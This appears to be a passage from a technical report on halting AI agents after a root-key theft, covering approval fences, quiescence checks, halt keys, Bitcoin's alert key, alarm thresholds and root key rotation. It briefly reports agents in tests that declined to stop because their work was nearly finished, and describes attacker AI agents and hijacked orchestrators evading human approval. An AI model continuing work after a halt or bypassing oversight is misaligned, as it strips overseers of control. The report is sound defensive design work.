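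In step 4, all the evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose one manager approves an invoice, the supplier then changes it, and a second manager approves the new version but later withdraws that approval. A fence that checked separately for a live approval and for one matching the current invoice would accept the first manager's approval as live and the second's as matching, although nobody still approves the new version. Santos-Grueiro's design rejects this combination because every piece of evidence must identify the approval it came from.

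Step 5 closes the gap between checking and acting. Santos-Grueiro tested two designs that checked the approval just before the write but not as part of it. Both refused approvals that the owner had already withdrawn, but let the action through in all 15 runs where the owner withdrew approval after the check.

A single transaction is harder to arrange when different organisations run the approval service and the payment service. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a single-use permit for one exact action, and the payment service uses it up as it makes the payment. The permit stays valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval in the meantime. If a permit lasts for τ seconds and each clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the payment can happen at most

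τ + 2ε

seconds after the approval service issued the permit. With a ten-second permit and clocks accurate to half a second, that is 11 seconds. Shorter permits narrow the gap but may expire before honest agents can use them. On cloud servers, about 96% of actions finished within a 100-millisecond limit and nearly all within 300 milliseconds, when the agents weren't competing to change the same record.

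Khan's fence, called SoundGate, holds each action until someone decides on it, keeps refusing rejected actions, releases each action only once and refuses everything from a cancelled run. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action took effect during a pause. In 20 customer service sessions, it also released all 20 legitimate changes that the agent submitted, typically delaying each by about one millisecond.

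These results depend on every action passing through the fence, and a developer who forgets to connect one tool leaves a way around it. Khan reduces this risk with operating system rules that let a tool's process reach only the fence over the network, so a forgotten tool fails visibly instead of acting unchecked. If the fence is unreachable, the tool must not act. Neither design can undo an action that a service has already committed.

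### Root-scoped quiescence

A fence can refuse an action, but a company with hundreds of services also needs to know when the whole halt is complete. Zhu and Wang propose a test for this called root-scoped quiescence, where a root is the original grant of authority for some work. The root could be the company's root key or something narrower, such as one manager's authorisation. A halt passes the test when no listed service will accept another action that relies on the withdrawn authority, and when there is a record of every action that was still open at the halt or was accepted before the fences were in place.

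A central ledger gives each root a numbered period, and every grant includes that number. Suppose the company's root is in period 7. During a halt at 14:02:00, the ledger retires period 7 and moves to period 8 in one step. The same step freezes the list of services to check and messages to trace. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority under period 7, but work that already has such authority can continue until a fence stops it.

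**Every service needs a fence.** When a service learns of the change, it puts up a fence against period 7, which means it refuses requests made under that period. If the payment service does this at 14:02:03, it refuses the transfer at 14:05. A transfer it accepted at 14:02:01 stands, and the service issues a signed receipt for it so that staff can identify late actions they may need to reverse.

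**A complete halt accounts for messages in transit.** Suppose the queue sends its last message, a payment, and reports that it is empty. The worker hasn't received the message yet, so it reports that it has no work. Both reports are true, but the payment is still on its way. Each message therefore has a unique identifier, and its record must end by showing that a listed service accepted it, a fence refused it or it expired. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

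**Work that another root supports can continue.** Suppose a shared program converts currencies for the company and a partner, and authority from either is enough to run it. When the company retires its root, the program can keep running under the partner's root, but only after a recorded switch that repeats the authorisation check and covers exactly the same remaining work. A job that needs authority from both must stop when either is lost.

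**Report the result.** Each service signs a report, and a separate verifier combines them into one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | When the verifier gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | All fences are up and the records account for all work and messages | The payment service refused the transfer and closed the reservation |
| Not stopped | There is proof that something can still act, or that a fence failed | The reservation is still open |
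| Cannot tell | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The bank can't list its pending transfers |

A verdict of "cannot tell" never changes to "stopped" because a timeout has expired. If one service is known to be active and another doesn't answer, the verdict is "not stopped".

Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never wrongly reports "stopped" if eleven assumptions hold. This table combines them into nine.

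| Assumption | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| All authority comes through the ledger, which never reopens a retired period | Someone could issue new grants under period 7 |
| Nobody can forge records or signatures | A false report could hide a live payment |
| The list of services and routes is complete | An unlisted service could still act |
| All work records whose authority it uses | The halt could miss the reservation |
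| Each fence puts actions in a strict order and finds all open work | An action could slip through as the fence goes up |
| Each message has one identifier and one recorded outcome | A message could get lost between two reports |
| A switch to another root happens in one step, for the same work | Work could continue on the retired authority |
| A crash never undoes a record or a fence | Restarting a service could reopen it |
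| Services eventually answer, and open work is finite | The halt might never reach "stopped" |

The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures, so it doesn't cover the theft of a key that signs ledger entries or service reports. A company using this method after a root key theft would have to protect those records with keys that don't depend on the root, just as a log's witnesses would need independent keys.

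Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, and all 17 ended as specified. In three of them, the agent confirmed the cancellation, but an action it had already scheduled arrived afterwards and went through. Two of these cases used cancellation alone. In the third, the ledger had retired the period but the service had no fence. With both measures in place, the service refused the action in two further cases. It still did so after a restart, and when a program was using an outdated copy of the ledger.

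Of the 17 cases, 11 received a verdict, which was "stopped" in six, "not stopped" in three and "cannot tell" in two. The other six tested cancellation alone or checked that the software refused invalid records. A separately written checker gave the same results for all 17 cases and rejected 44 deliberately altered records.

The test ran on local files with simulated actions and involved no real payment provider, queue or agent protocol. It supports the claim that the fence made the difference, because the same scheduled action was tested under different controls. It doesn't show that existing services can supply the evidence the verifier needs. If a bank couldn't list its pending transfers or confirm that it had blocked them, the company's result would be "cannot tell", however well its own systems worked.

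### When stopping midway does harm

Stopping an agent partway through a task can do more damage than letting it finish. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database and has already deleted some of the old ones, an immediate halt might leave neither database complete.

The EU's AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that such rules rarely define a safe state. Perez compares agents with older systems. Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, and stopping it is usually safe, although a sudden stop can injure riders. A process plant needs to shut down in sequence, and stopping one train can affect others on the network. With agents, control is spread among several organisations, and stopping one part may leave the rest running.

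IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines, provides a more precise model with three stop categories. The agent versions in the table are analogies and not part of the standard.

| Category | What the machine does | A similar stop for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power to its moving parts immediately | Every fence refuses everything at once |
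| 1 | Brakes under power, then loses power | The agent completes a few closing steps, then loses its authority |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The agent pauses and keeps its authority |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. Similarly, a paused agent that still has valid credentials could start acting again. Pausing is useful while staff look into an odd result, but it isn't a complete halt.

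Category 1 suits the database example, provided the agent doesn't choose its own closing steps. Munirathinam's halt rule allows an agent to take the minimal step needed to leave a safe state, which a model could interpret broadly. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, some agents said they hadn't stopped because their work was nearly finished. It would be safer for the company to list the closing steps for each kind of task in advance. The fences could then accept only those steps for, say, two minutes and refuse everything else. For the payment, the only permitted step might be to release the reservation.

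The order of the steps can matter too. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) considers a task set to start when an agent's regular signal, or heartbeat, stops. Staff have to disable that task before they stop the agent, or the halt will trigger it. A company that uses heartbeats to control its agents should look for backup jobs that start this way.

If the root key has been stolen, a closing period for everything under the root would also give the thief two more minutes, so Category 0 is safer for any action that moves money, releases data or creates credentials. Genuine agents may be left with half-finished work, such as the database move. The company can complete it by hand or with temporary credentials for the closing steps, signed by a key that the stolen root never certified.

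## Who may order a halt, and on what evidence

Before a halt can take effect, someone has to order it, and every verifier has to be able to tell that the order is genuine. A thief gets more time if orders are hard to give, but an attacker can use them to shut the company down if they are easy to give or forge.

### A key that can only stop things

The example company shouldn't sign halt orders with its root key. That key is in a safe, and gathering the signers may take two days, but a halt may have to start within minutes. If the company is halting its agents because the root key was stolen, the thief could also use the key to sign an order to resume.

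The company therefore needs separate halt keys. Administrators install the public halves on each verifier alongside the trust anchor, and verifiers must not accept a halt key just because the root has certified it. Keyholders must be able to use their halt keys at any hour, so they carry them on small hardware devices instead of locking them in a safe. This makes a halt key easier to steal than the root key, so it should have as little power as possible.

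Verifiers accept only a few fixed commands from a halt key, such as "accept no new certificates" or "refuse all payments". The key can't create credentials, install a trust anchor or lift a halt. It also can't stop the issuance log, the revocation lists or the fences, so a thief can't use a "halt" to switch off the company's defences.

A halt order needs its own route to the verifiers as well:

1. A holder chooses a command and signs it, together with the time and the next number in that holder's own sequence.
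2. The holder's device posts the order at two addresses run by different hosting companies. Neither depends on the root key for its security.
3. Each verifier fetches both addresses every ten seconds. It checks the signature, and it ignores any order whose number isn't higher than the last one from the same holder, so an attacker can't replay an old order.
4. The verifier applies the order and saves it to disk, so that a restart doesn't lift the halt.

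An order to resume must have signatures from different keys. It must also name the halt it lifts, because otherwise an attacker could save a genuine resume order from one incident and reuse it in the next.

### One person to halt, several to resume

Suppose five people have halt keys. Each person has a 60% chance of responding to a call within five minutes, and each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others.

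| Signatures needed | Chance that enough holders respond in time | Chance per year that thieves get enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 9.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 0.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.008% |

If a halt took three signatures, the company would fail to stop in time in about a third of emergencies. The argument for letting one person order a halt is that a needless halt loses some hours of work, while a missed one may let a thief take money that nobody can recover. The same reasoning favors requiring three signatures to resume, since waiting another hour for the third is annoying, but resuming too early gives the thief access again.

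If one signature is enough to order a halt, there is almost a one in ten chance each year that a thief gets the power to stop the whole company (last column). A key holder could also sign in a panic, over a grudge or under threat. The strict rule for resuming makes such a halt worse, because the agents stay idle until three people agree that nothing is wrong.

A middle option is to limit how long a single person's halt lasts. The halt stops everything for an hour. If no second holder confirms it by then, it narrows to a ban on payments and other high-risk actions, which stays in place until three holders lift it. Until then, the same person can't order another full halt alone. Each holder also needs their own key, so the company can see who gave an order and remove that person's key without replacing the others.

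### Bitcoin's alert key

Bitcoin once had a single key for emergency stops, and everyone who held it had an identical copy. In 2010 a software bug let someone create bitcoins from nothing. *Development of alert system*, written afterwards by Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, satoshi, described a message that would spread through the whole network if signed with one private key. The message displayed a warning and blocked six commands that programs used to send money or check what they had received, so automated websites would stop trading until their operators had upgraded or investigated the problem.

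Users objected at once. One asked whether a government could arrest Satoshi, demand the key and shut down the network. Others wanted the feature off by default. Satoshi left it on but added a switch to ignore it, arguing that a surprise outage was better than a thief emptying a website's funds.

According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Alert system*, alerts could block commands until version 0.3.20, after which they mainly displayed text. Perry (2011), in *Removed alert system from main.cpp*, proposed removing the alerts altogether because someone could still misuse them. The developer Gavin Andresen objected that Bitcoin needed a way to broadcast a message in an emergency.

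At first only Satoshi had Bitcoin's alert key. Andresen later had a copy, and so did theymos (2011), who ran the main Bitcoin forum. Maxwell (2016) recounts in *Completing the retirement of the alert system* that a developer gave another copy to the exchange Mt. Gox. Attackers later broke into Mt. Gox's systems, and Japanese police took equipment belonging to its chief executive, so Maxwell considered the key probably compromised. Since every copy was identical, nobody could tell which holder had sent an alert, and the project couldn't take the key back from people who had left.

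*Remove p2p alert system* (btcdrak, March 2016) proposed removing the alert system from Bitcoin's main software. In the debate that followed, the maintainer Wladimir van der Laan pointed out that hardly anyone tested the alert code and that developers had never agreed which emergencies justified an alert. They hadn't sent one about a flaw that let attackers on the same local network run code on users' computers. They also had no safe way to replace the key that signed alerts. Opponents of removal answered that almost nobody would read the mailing list meant to take over from the alerts. Van der Laan was open to a better system, in which several developers would have to sign each message, the public would know who held which key, and keys would change on a schedule.

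The developers removed the feature that year. In January 2017 they sent a final alert, which said that the key was compromised and was supposed to block all later alerts. They also planned to publish the private key so that nobody would trust its signatures any more, but first they reviewed the old code. They found that it was more dangerous than they had known, because it set no limit on the number of alerts it stored (Bishop, 2018, *Alert key disclosure*). Anyone with the key could send alerts until a computer ran out of memory and crashed.

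The final alert, which was meant to disable the key, also had a flaw. When a new alert arrived, the software checked whether it cancelled any older ones before checking whether the final alert blocked it, so an attacker with the key could cancel the final alert. The developers delayed publication until July 2018, when less than 4% of the network's computers still ran vulnerable software.

Many Bitcoin users opposed the key because they didn't want anyone to have special authority over the network. That objection hardly applies to a company, whose managers already have authority over its agents, but the practical failures could recur there. A company that gave all five holders the same halt key couldn't trace a false order or shut out one dishonest holder. The crashes also show that code for stopping a system can add new ways to attack it, even if the key is only meant to stop things. The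 example company should limit the size and number of halt orders. It should also use fixed commands instead of free text, because a thief could have used the free text in Bitcoin's design to send every user a link to malicious software.

### False halts as attacks

An attacker can profit from stopping a company without stealing anything, by demanding a ransom, harming a competitor or distracting staff from another intrusion. If a needless halt costs the example company $200,000, an attacker who causes one every month costs it $2.4 million a year. After a few such halts, staff may also start ignoring the alarms, which makes it easier to get away with a real theft.

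An attacker can force a halt without stealing a halt key. Where credentials depend on a regular heartbeat signal, an attacker can block the signal, and Deochake notes that a verifier can't distinguish this blocking from a real revocation. If the company halts automatically after certain alarms, an attacker can set one off on purpose, for example by using a credential they recognise as a decoy.

Verifiers should obey a signed halt order at once but respond more gradually when they merely stop receiving a signal. In that case, they could refuse high-risk actions immediately and all other actions after an hour. An attacker who floods the network for ten minutes would then delay some payments without stopping the whole company. The drawback is that a thief who has the root key and can also block the signal would get up to an hour of low-risk access, such as reading ordinary files.

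### Triggers from strongest to weakest

A trigger is strong if it goes off much more often when the root key is compromised than when the key is safe. This ranking of triggers is a judgement based on how many innocent explanations each one has.

| Rank | Trigger | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A certificate with a valid root signature is missing from the log | The logging software failed after a genuine ceremony |
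| 2 | The root key has made more signatures than the records show | Staff forgot to record a test or a failed attempt |
| 3 | Someone uses a decoy credential | A curious employee or a security scanner tried it |
| 4 | Something is wrong at a key ceremony, such as a broken seal | Wear, careless packing or poor paperwork |
| 5 | An outsider reports a problem | The report is mistaken, or concerns something else |
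| 6 | Agents behave unusually | New work, a software bug, or a prompt injection |

The top two kinds of evidence are strong because the root signs only about five times a year, so staff can check every signature against the ceremony records in minutes. A missing log entry ranks higher because it can reveal a forgery made with a copied key, which doesn't change the signature count. A logged certificate that nobody approved is just as serious as one missing from the log.

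A decoy is a credential that no genuine agent has any reason to use. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) analyses ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks. A Japanese summary by @IT, *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, reports that Microsoft found decoys and similar traps reduced attack traffic and detected attackers with high precision. An intruder who uses a decoy has reached the place where it was stored, but that place may be far from the root key. A company can learn more by placing a fake backup of the root key among papers or files that only someone looking for the real one would search.

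A torn evidence bag at a key ceremony may mean nothing, but a missing security module or activation card is a reason to halt, because whoever has it may be able to sign.

Outside reports rank low because most turn out to be about something else. Yet outsiders raised the alarm about Storm-0558, the forged Google certificate and the certificates for 1.1.1.1. A report is much stronger if it includes the suspicious credential, because staff can then check the signature and search the log. If the credential is valid but missing from the log, the report belongs in the first row. The company should have someone on call who can do these checks, so that a good report doesn't wait in a queue as Cloudflare's did.

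Unusual behaviour is the weakest evidence of a root key compromise, though it can reveal some attacks very clearly. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that one group, Storm-0940, made more than 151,000 failed attempts to sign in to Microsoft 365 during a campaign that used ARTEX, with up to 2,900 failures a minute. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that future tools may be stealthier, and a thief who can forge credentials doesn't need to guess passwords. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a piece sponsored by the security firm GitGuardian, points out that a valid credential produces a valid sign-in, which doesn't trigger alarms that look for failed attempts.

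### Deciding with numbers

Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has compromised the root key. The company's alarm goes off on 90% of compromised days and misfires on 1% of safe days. Over 10,000 days, the key is compromised on 10, and the alarm catches 9 of them. It also misfires about 100 times on the other 9,990 days. So only 9 alarms in about 109 are real, and the chance of compromise after one alarm is

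0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

or about 8%. If two independent alarms of this quality go off on the same day, the chance is

0.001 × 0.9² / (0.001 × 0.9² + 0.999 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.89

or about 89%.

Whether 8% is enough depends on the costs. Let p be the chance of compromise, C the cost of a needless halt and L the loss that a timely halt prevents. Halting wastes C with a chance of 1 − p, and carrying on loses L with a chance of p. The company should therefore halt when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

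p > C / (C + L)

If a needless halt costs $200,000 (C) and failing to halt during a real compromise costs $20 million (L), a halt is justified when the probability of compromise exceeds 0.2 / 20.2, or about 1%. A single alarm meets that threshold even though eleven in twelve alarms are false, because the probability of compromise is then about 8%. It would still justify a halt if a needless one cost up to about $1.8 million.

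This result depends heavily on the assumed daily risk of compromise. If that risk is 1 in 1,000 and each day is independent, the company has a 31% chance of at least one compromise a year, which is very high for a key in a safe. The next table changes the daily risk but keeps the same alarms.

| Chance of compromise per day | Chance per year | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
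| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 8.3% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.09% | 7.5% |

With a well-protected root, one ordinary alarm leaves the chance of compromise below the 1% threshold, but two still raise it above. A stronger alarm can be enough on its own. If the check for unlogged certificates also catches 90% of compromises but gives a false alarm on only one day in 100,000, then a single alarm from it means a 47% chance of compromise, even in the last row.

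Two alarms count as independent only if they don't tend to misfire together. If both rely on the same log server, one fault can set off both. If the second alarm goes off in half of the cases where the first misfires, the chance of compromise when both go off is 14% in the first row, instead of 89%. A signature count read from the security module and a report from a partner company are a better pair than two programs that read the same log.

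The estimates of C and L will be rough, but because L is a hundred times C here, they can be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing most decisions. An attacker who triggers alarms on purpose is a bigger problem, because the 1% misfire rate no longer holds. After a run of unexplained false alarms, the company should look for someone causing them before it raises its threshold.

### Halting in stages

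Stopping everything at once is the most disruptive response. The company can instead freeze issuance first, then block high-risk actions such as payments, data exports and the creation of new credentials, and stop the remaining work last. Zhu and Wang's protocol also freezes issuance before the services put up their fences.

An early stage disrupts less work but prevents less damage. If the company switches off its four issuing keys for an hour, about eight of its 200 orchestrators reach the end of their 24-hour certificates and stop, assuming that renewals are spread evenly over the day. The freeze shuts out an intruder who gets certificates from the company's own issuing service, but not someone with a copy of the root key. Blocking high-risk actions prevents most of the damage from a copied key, because an intruder who can only read invoices harms the company less than one who can redirect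 the payments.

The company should therefore compare what each stage adds to the previous one. The amounts here are assumptions that add up to the same $200,000 and $20 million as before.

| Stage | Extra cost if needless | Extra loss prevented | Worth doing if the chance of compromise exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze issuance | $2,000 | $2 million | 0.1% |
| Block high-risk actions | $38,000 | $14 million | 0.3% |
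| Stop everything else | $160,000 | $4 million | 3.8% |

If the daily risk of compromise is 1 in 1,000, one alarm raises the chance to 8.3%, which justifies all three stages. At 1 in 10,000, the chance after an alarm is 0.9%, so the company should block high-risk actions but let the other agents keep working while staff investigate. The simple rule allows only a full halt or nothing, so under it the company would have done nothing. At 1 in 100,000, one alarm falls just short of the threshold for a freeze.

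Who a halt harms depends on the system. After an attack with ARTEX, the European Commission had to shut down its staff's human resources platform and a system for reimbursing medical expenses, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*. The example company should list in advance the agents whose work people can't wait for, and keep those agents out of the early stages where it can.

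### Automatic halts and human decisions

In November 2026 Microsoft disclosed an intrusion that left almost no time for a person to respond. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose AI agents searched GitHub for secrets that applications use to sign in. In one case an agent found such a secret in public code and used it to sign in to the victim's cloud systems as the application. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a store for passwords and keys. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but it succeeded about 28 seconds later without human help.

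Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that the five minutes come from a single case, not an average. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* adds that Microsoft attributed this case to agentic software in general, not to ARTEX by name.

In a second case, an attacker made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes, and most of the targeted accounts were lost. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that the timing suggested the attempts were automated. Locks the victim had set up earlier blocked some of the deletions without anyone having to decide. Another stolen identity had been used to explore the victim's systems for about 15.5 hours, so an alarm on that activity might have given a person time to act.

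The stolen credentials belonged to ordinary applications and neither case involved a root key, but someone with a stolen root key could use the same tools at the same speed. If a staff member takes five minutes to answer an alarm and ten to decide, the halt starts after 15 minutes, too late to stop either the five-minute theft or the seven-minute deletion. An automatic rule could stop the agent within seconds of an alarm.

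If the alarm misfires on 1% of days, or between three and four times a year, automatically stopping everything would waste about $730,000 a year, while only freezing issuance and blocking high-risk actions would waste about $146,000. If the risk of compromise is 1 in 10,000 a day and a human decision would always come too late, automating those two stages would prevent an average of about $526,000 in losses a year. Automating the third stage, which stops everything else, would prevent another $131,000 but waste another $584,000. The company should therefore automate the first two stages and leave the third to a person.

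Microsoft's annual threat report for 2026 calls too much reliance on human approval "a systemic risk", because the system under attack often decides whether to involve a person, according to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*. If a hijacked orchestrator decides which requests are unusual enough for a manager to see, it can withhold any request it chooses. The program that raises the alarm should therefore run outside the agents and rely on evidence they can't change. Any halt key holder should be able to order a halt without waiting for an alarm.

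An automatic rule shouldn't be able to lift a halt. An attacker may be able to silence an alarm, for example by pausing the theft, and the agents would then resume while the attacker still had the key.

### The Salesloft Drift shutdown

In August 2025 the software company Salesloft cut off Drift, its AI chat agent for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and customer records. Attackers had stolen the OAuth tokens for these connections and used them to export large amounts of data, which they searched for passwords and cloud access keys. The Hacker News (2025) reported Google's estimate that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

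| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known theft of data |
| 18 August | Latest known theft of data |
| 20 August | Salesloft announces a security issue and the end of all connections between Drift and Salesforce |
| 26 August | Google publishes a warning about the thefts |

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* reports that Salesloft said it had revoked the connections "proactively". But Salesloft announced this 12 days after the thefts began and two days after the last known one, according to Google's dates for the thefts. *'Widespread Data Theft' Impacts Salesforce-Salesloft Drift Users* reports that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens together.

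The halt disconnected Drift from Salesforce for every customer that had linked them, including those the attackers hadn't touched, until each customer signed in again. That disruption was minor compared with the loss of customer records, so an earlier halt would have been worthwhile even on weak evidence.

In its notice, Salesloft told customers to reconnect but didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens, as KrebsOnSecurity (2025) points out. Customers who relied on the notice had no reason to check the exported data for stolen passwords until Google's warning six days later. Revoking Drift's tokens didn't disable those passwords, and Google advised customers to replace the credentials of every service connected to Drift. A halt order sent to partner companies should therefore give the reason, or at least list the credentials they should treat as stolen.

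### Stop duties in law

Deochake cites Articles 9 and 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring shutdown mechanisms in high-risk systems. Article 14 requires a stop button or similar procedure, while Article 9 covers risk management in general.

Other articles of the Act require organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation that has reason to believe the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

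"Reason to believe" is a lower standard than proof, so a company can't wait until it is certain. But the Act sets no probability threshold, doesn't require a separate halt key and doesn't specify how many people must agree to resume. A stolen root key would trigger these duties only if the forged agents could cause the kinds of harm the Act covers, and many business agents fall outside the high-risk category.

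### The case for drills

When satoshi announced the alert system, one user asked how to simulate an alert to test their own service. Six years later, van der Laan described the code as hardly tested, and the developers found its worst flaws only while removing it. Bitcoin Wiki's *Contingency plans* still listed satoshi as an emergency contact and advised emailing him, even though he was believed to be gone.

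The example company can test its halt in parts. It can call the five key holders at random hours and time their responses, to replace the assumed 60% with a measured figure. It can send a signed order that covers only a test service, to check that every verifier fetches and applies it. Twice a year, it can block high-risk actions in one department for ten minutes, to see how much a real halt disrupts work. Staff should also rehearse resuming, since it takes more people than halting.

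Drills interrupt work, and frequent ones may lead staff to assume that every alarm is an exercise. An attacker who knows the schedule could strike during a drill. The company can reduce these risks by keeping drills short, telling only a few people the date and letting anyone involved declare a real emergency with an agreed phrase.

Even if a halt works in twelve monthly drills in a row, its true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. The company learns more from varying the conditions, for example by running one drill with the main network down and another with two key holders on holiday.

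## Replacing the root and restarting

One keyholder can halt the example company's agents, but replacing the root takes much stronger proof, because verifiers will accept whatever the new root key signs. After a theft, a signature from the old root key can't serve as that proof, since the thief could use the same key to name a different successor.

### Four ways to introduce a new root

The company can deliver the new public key through a channel that doesn't depend on the old root. An administrator can carry it to each machine, or a management system with a separate key can install it. For a partner company, staff can send the key by any route and then read out its hash on a call to a number that both sides had on file before the theft. Using a separate channel works even if an attacker has copied every root key or the company has lost them all. It fails if the attacker also controls the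 channel, and it is slow when the verifiers belong to many organisations.

A second root, installed in advance, is faster. StJohns (2007), in *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors*, specifies this for the DNS and suggests one active key and one standby key, both of which verifiers already trust. The standby key signs nothing in normal use, so its owner can lock it in a safe. If someone steals the active key, the owner responds in four steps:

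1. Create a third key, which will become the new standby.
2. Write a new key list that marks the stolen key as revoked and includes the other two.
3. Sign the list with both the stolen key and the old standby key.
4. Publish the list. Verifiers drop the stolen key as soon as they see it and rely on the old standby. They accept the third key after 30 days.

Two rules hinder a thief who tries the same thing. Revoking a key requires a signature from that key, so a thief with the active key can't remove the standby. The thief can add their own key to a list, but a verifier waits 30 days before trusting it, and a single genuine list without that key restarts the wait. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that a thief would have to keep control for over a month. StJohns concedes that a determined attacker could still deceive an individual verifier by intercepting its traffic. The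 method works as long as one installed key is safe, so an owner with three keys can recover from the theft of two.

The 30-day waiting period is a problem for an owner who has only one root key. Suppose a thief copies the key, and the owner uses it to introduce a replacement. If the owner revokes the old key before the 30 days are up, verifiers also drop the replacement, because the only key that signed it has been revoked. Waiting gives the thief another month to use the old key. A DNS verifier with no trusted keys left treats the data as unsigned and accepts it unchecked, but an agent's verifier should refuse everything in that situation.

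The Update Framework (TUF) requires a quorum of old root keys to approve new ones. Suppose a company has five root keys, any three of which can approve a change, and thieves copy two of them. The company writes a new list with two replacements and signs it with three keys from the old list and three from the new one. A verifier checks both sets of signatures before it accepts the new list. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes this as a race in which the owner has to add new keys faster than an attacker can compromise them. According to TUF's description of its own design, an attacker with fewer keys than the threshold can't compromise a client. An attacker with three of the five can sign a list that leaves the company out, and the company then needs a separate channel to replace the root.

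Retired keys remain a risk on machines that missed the change. A contributor to the discussion *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction* warns against continuing to trust the first root list after several changes, since keys sometimes turn out to be weak, and cites a flaw in the Debian operating system that made some keys guessable. If the example company restores a verifier from a two-year-old backup, thieves with three retired keys could give it a false list before it receives the genuine ones. Administrators should install the newest list before reconnecting the machine.

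The fourth method is pre-rotation, in which the owner commits to the next key in advance, as in the relational identity design by Page and colleagues. Smith (2019), in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design*, developed it for identifiers that have no central registry. The example company could apply it to its root:

1. The company creates root keys 1 and 2, and stores root key 2 in a different safe without using it.
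2. Administrators install root key 1's public half on each verifier, together with a hash of root key 2's public half.
3. After a theft of root key 1, the company publishes root key 2's public half and a hash for a future root key 3. It signs both with root key 2.
4. Each verifier hashes the new public key, compares the result with the hash it has stored, checks the signature and switches.

A thief with root key 1 can't replace it with a key of their own, because only root key 2 matches the stored hash. The thief can still forge credentials until verifiers learn of the switch to root key 2, so pre-rotation keeps the company in control of the root but doesn't shorten the compromise window. Someone who steals root key 2 can make the switch first and lock the company out.

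Theft of a pre-rotated key would at least be visible, because the thief has to publish the switch to that key before using it. KERI records each switch in an append-only log, and outside witnesses can sign receipts for the entries. A thief with a standby key can forge credentials at once, because verifiers already accept that key.

| Method | Survives | Fails after |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channel | Theft or loss of every root key | Takeover of the channel |
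| Standby root | Theft or loss of one of the two keys | Theft or loss of both |
| Quorum, 3 of 5 | Theft of two keys, or loss of two | Theft or loss of three |
| Pre-rotation | Theft or loss of the current key | Theft or loss of the next key |

The last three methods all require preparation before the theft, and each has a case where only a separate channel will work. The company should therefore prepare that channel whatever else it chooses.

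### The DNS root key change of October 2026

On 11 October 2026 the DNS began using a new root key. Its verifiers are resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, and every resolver that checks signatures needs the root's public key. Because no single organisation manages all the resolvers, replacing the DNS root key is a far larger exercise than replacing one company's root.

| Date | Step |
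|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | IANA creates the new key and copies it to its second site |
| August 2024 | ICANN publishes the public key for software makers to include |
| 11 January 2025 | The new key joins the signed list in the DNS |
| February 2025 | The 30-day wait ends, and most reporting resolvers accept the key |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key replaces the old one in signing the list |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |

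Most resolvers learned the new key by the procedure StJohns specified, in which the old key signed a list containing the new one and the resolver waited 30 days before accepting it. Others received it with a software update. The long overlap also gave the DNS a standby root key. ICANN (2024) said it could switch to the new key sooner if necessary.

Some resolvers report which root keys they trust. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) found that more than 95% of these resolvers had the new key after about 500 days. Such reports are imperfect, and in 2017 they were so contradictory that ICANN postponed the first root key change by a year, partly to contact operators and software developers who had not added the new key. The change took place in October 2018, and ICANN's *The recent KSK rollover summary and next steps* (2018) found that resolver operators were well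 prepared.

Four days after the 2026 change, ICANN announced that the change had finished as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major public failures in the first days, but found two individual cases. An administrator reported that mail servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, so emails went undelivered. An owner of an ASUS router found that its software had only the old key.

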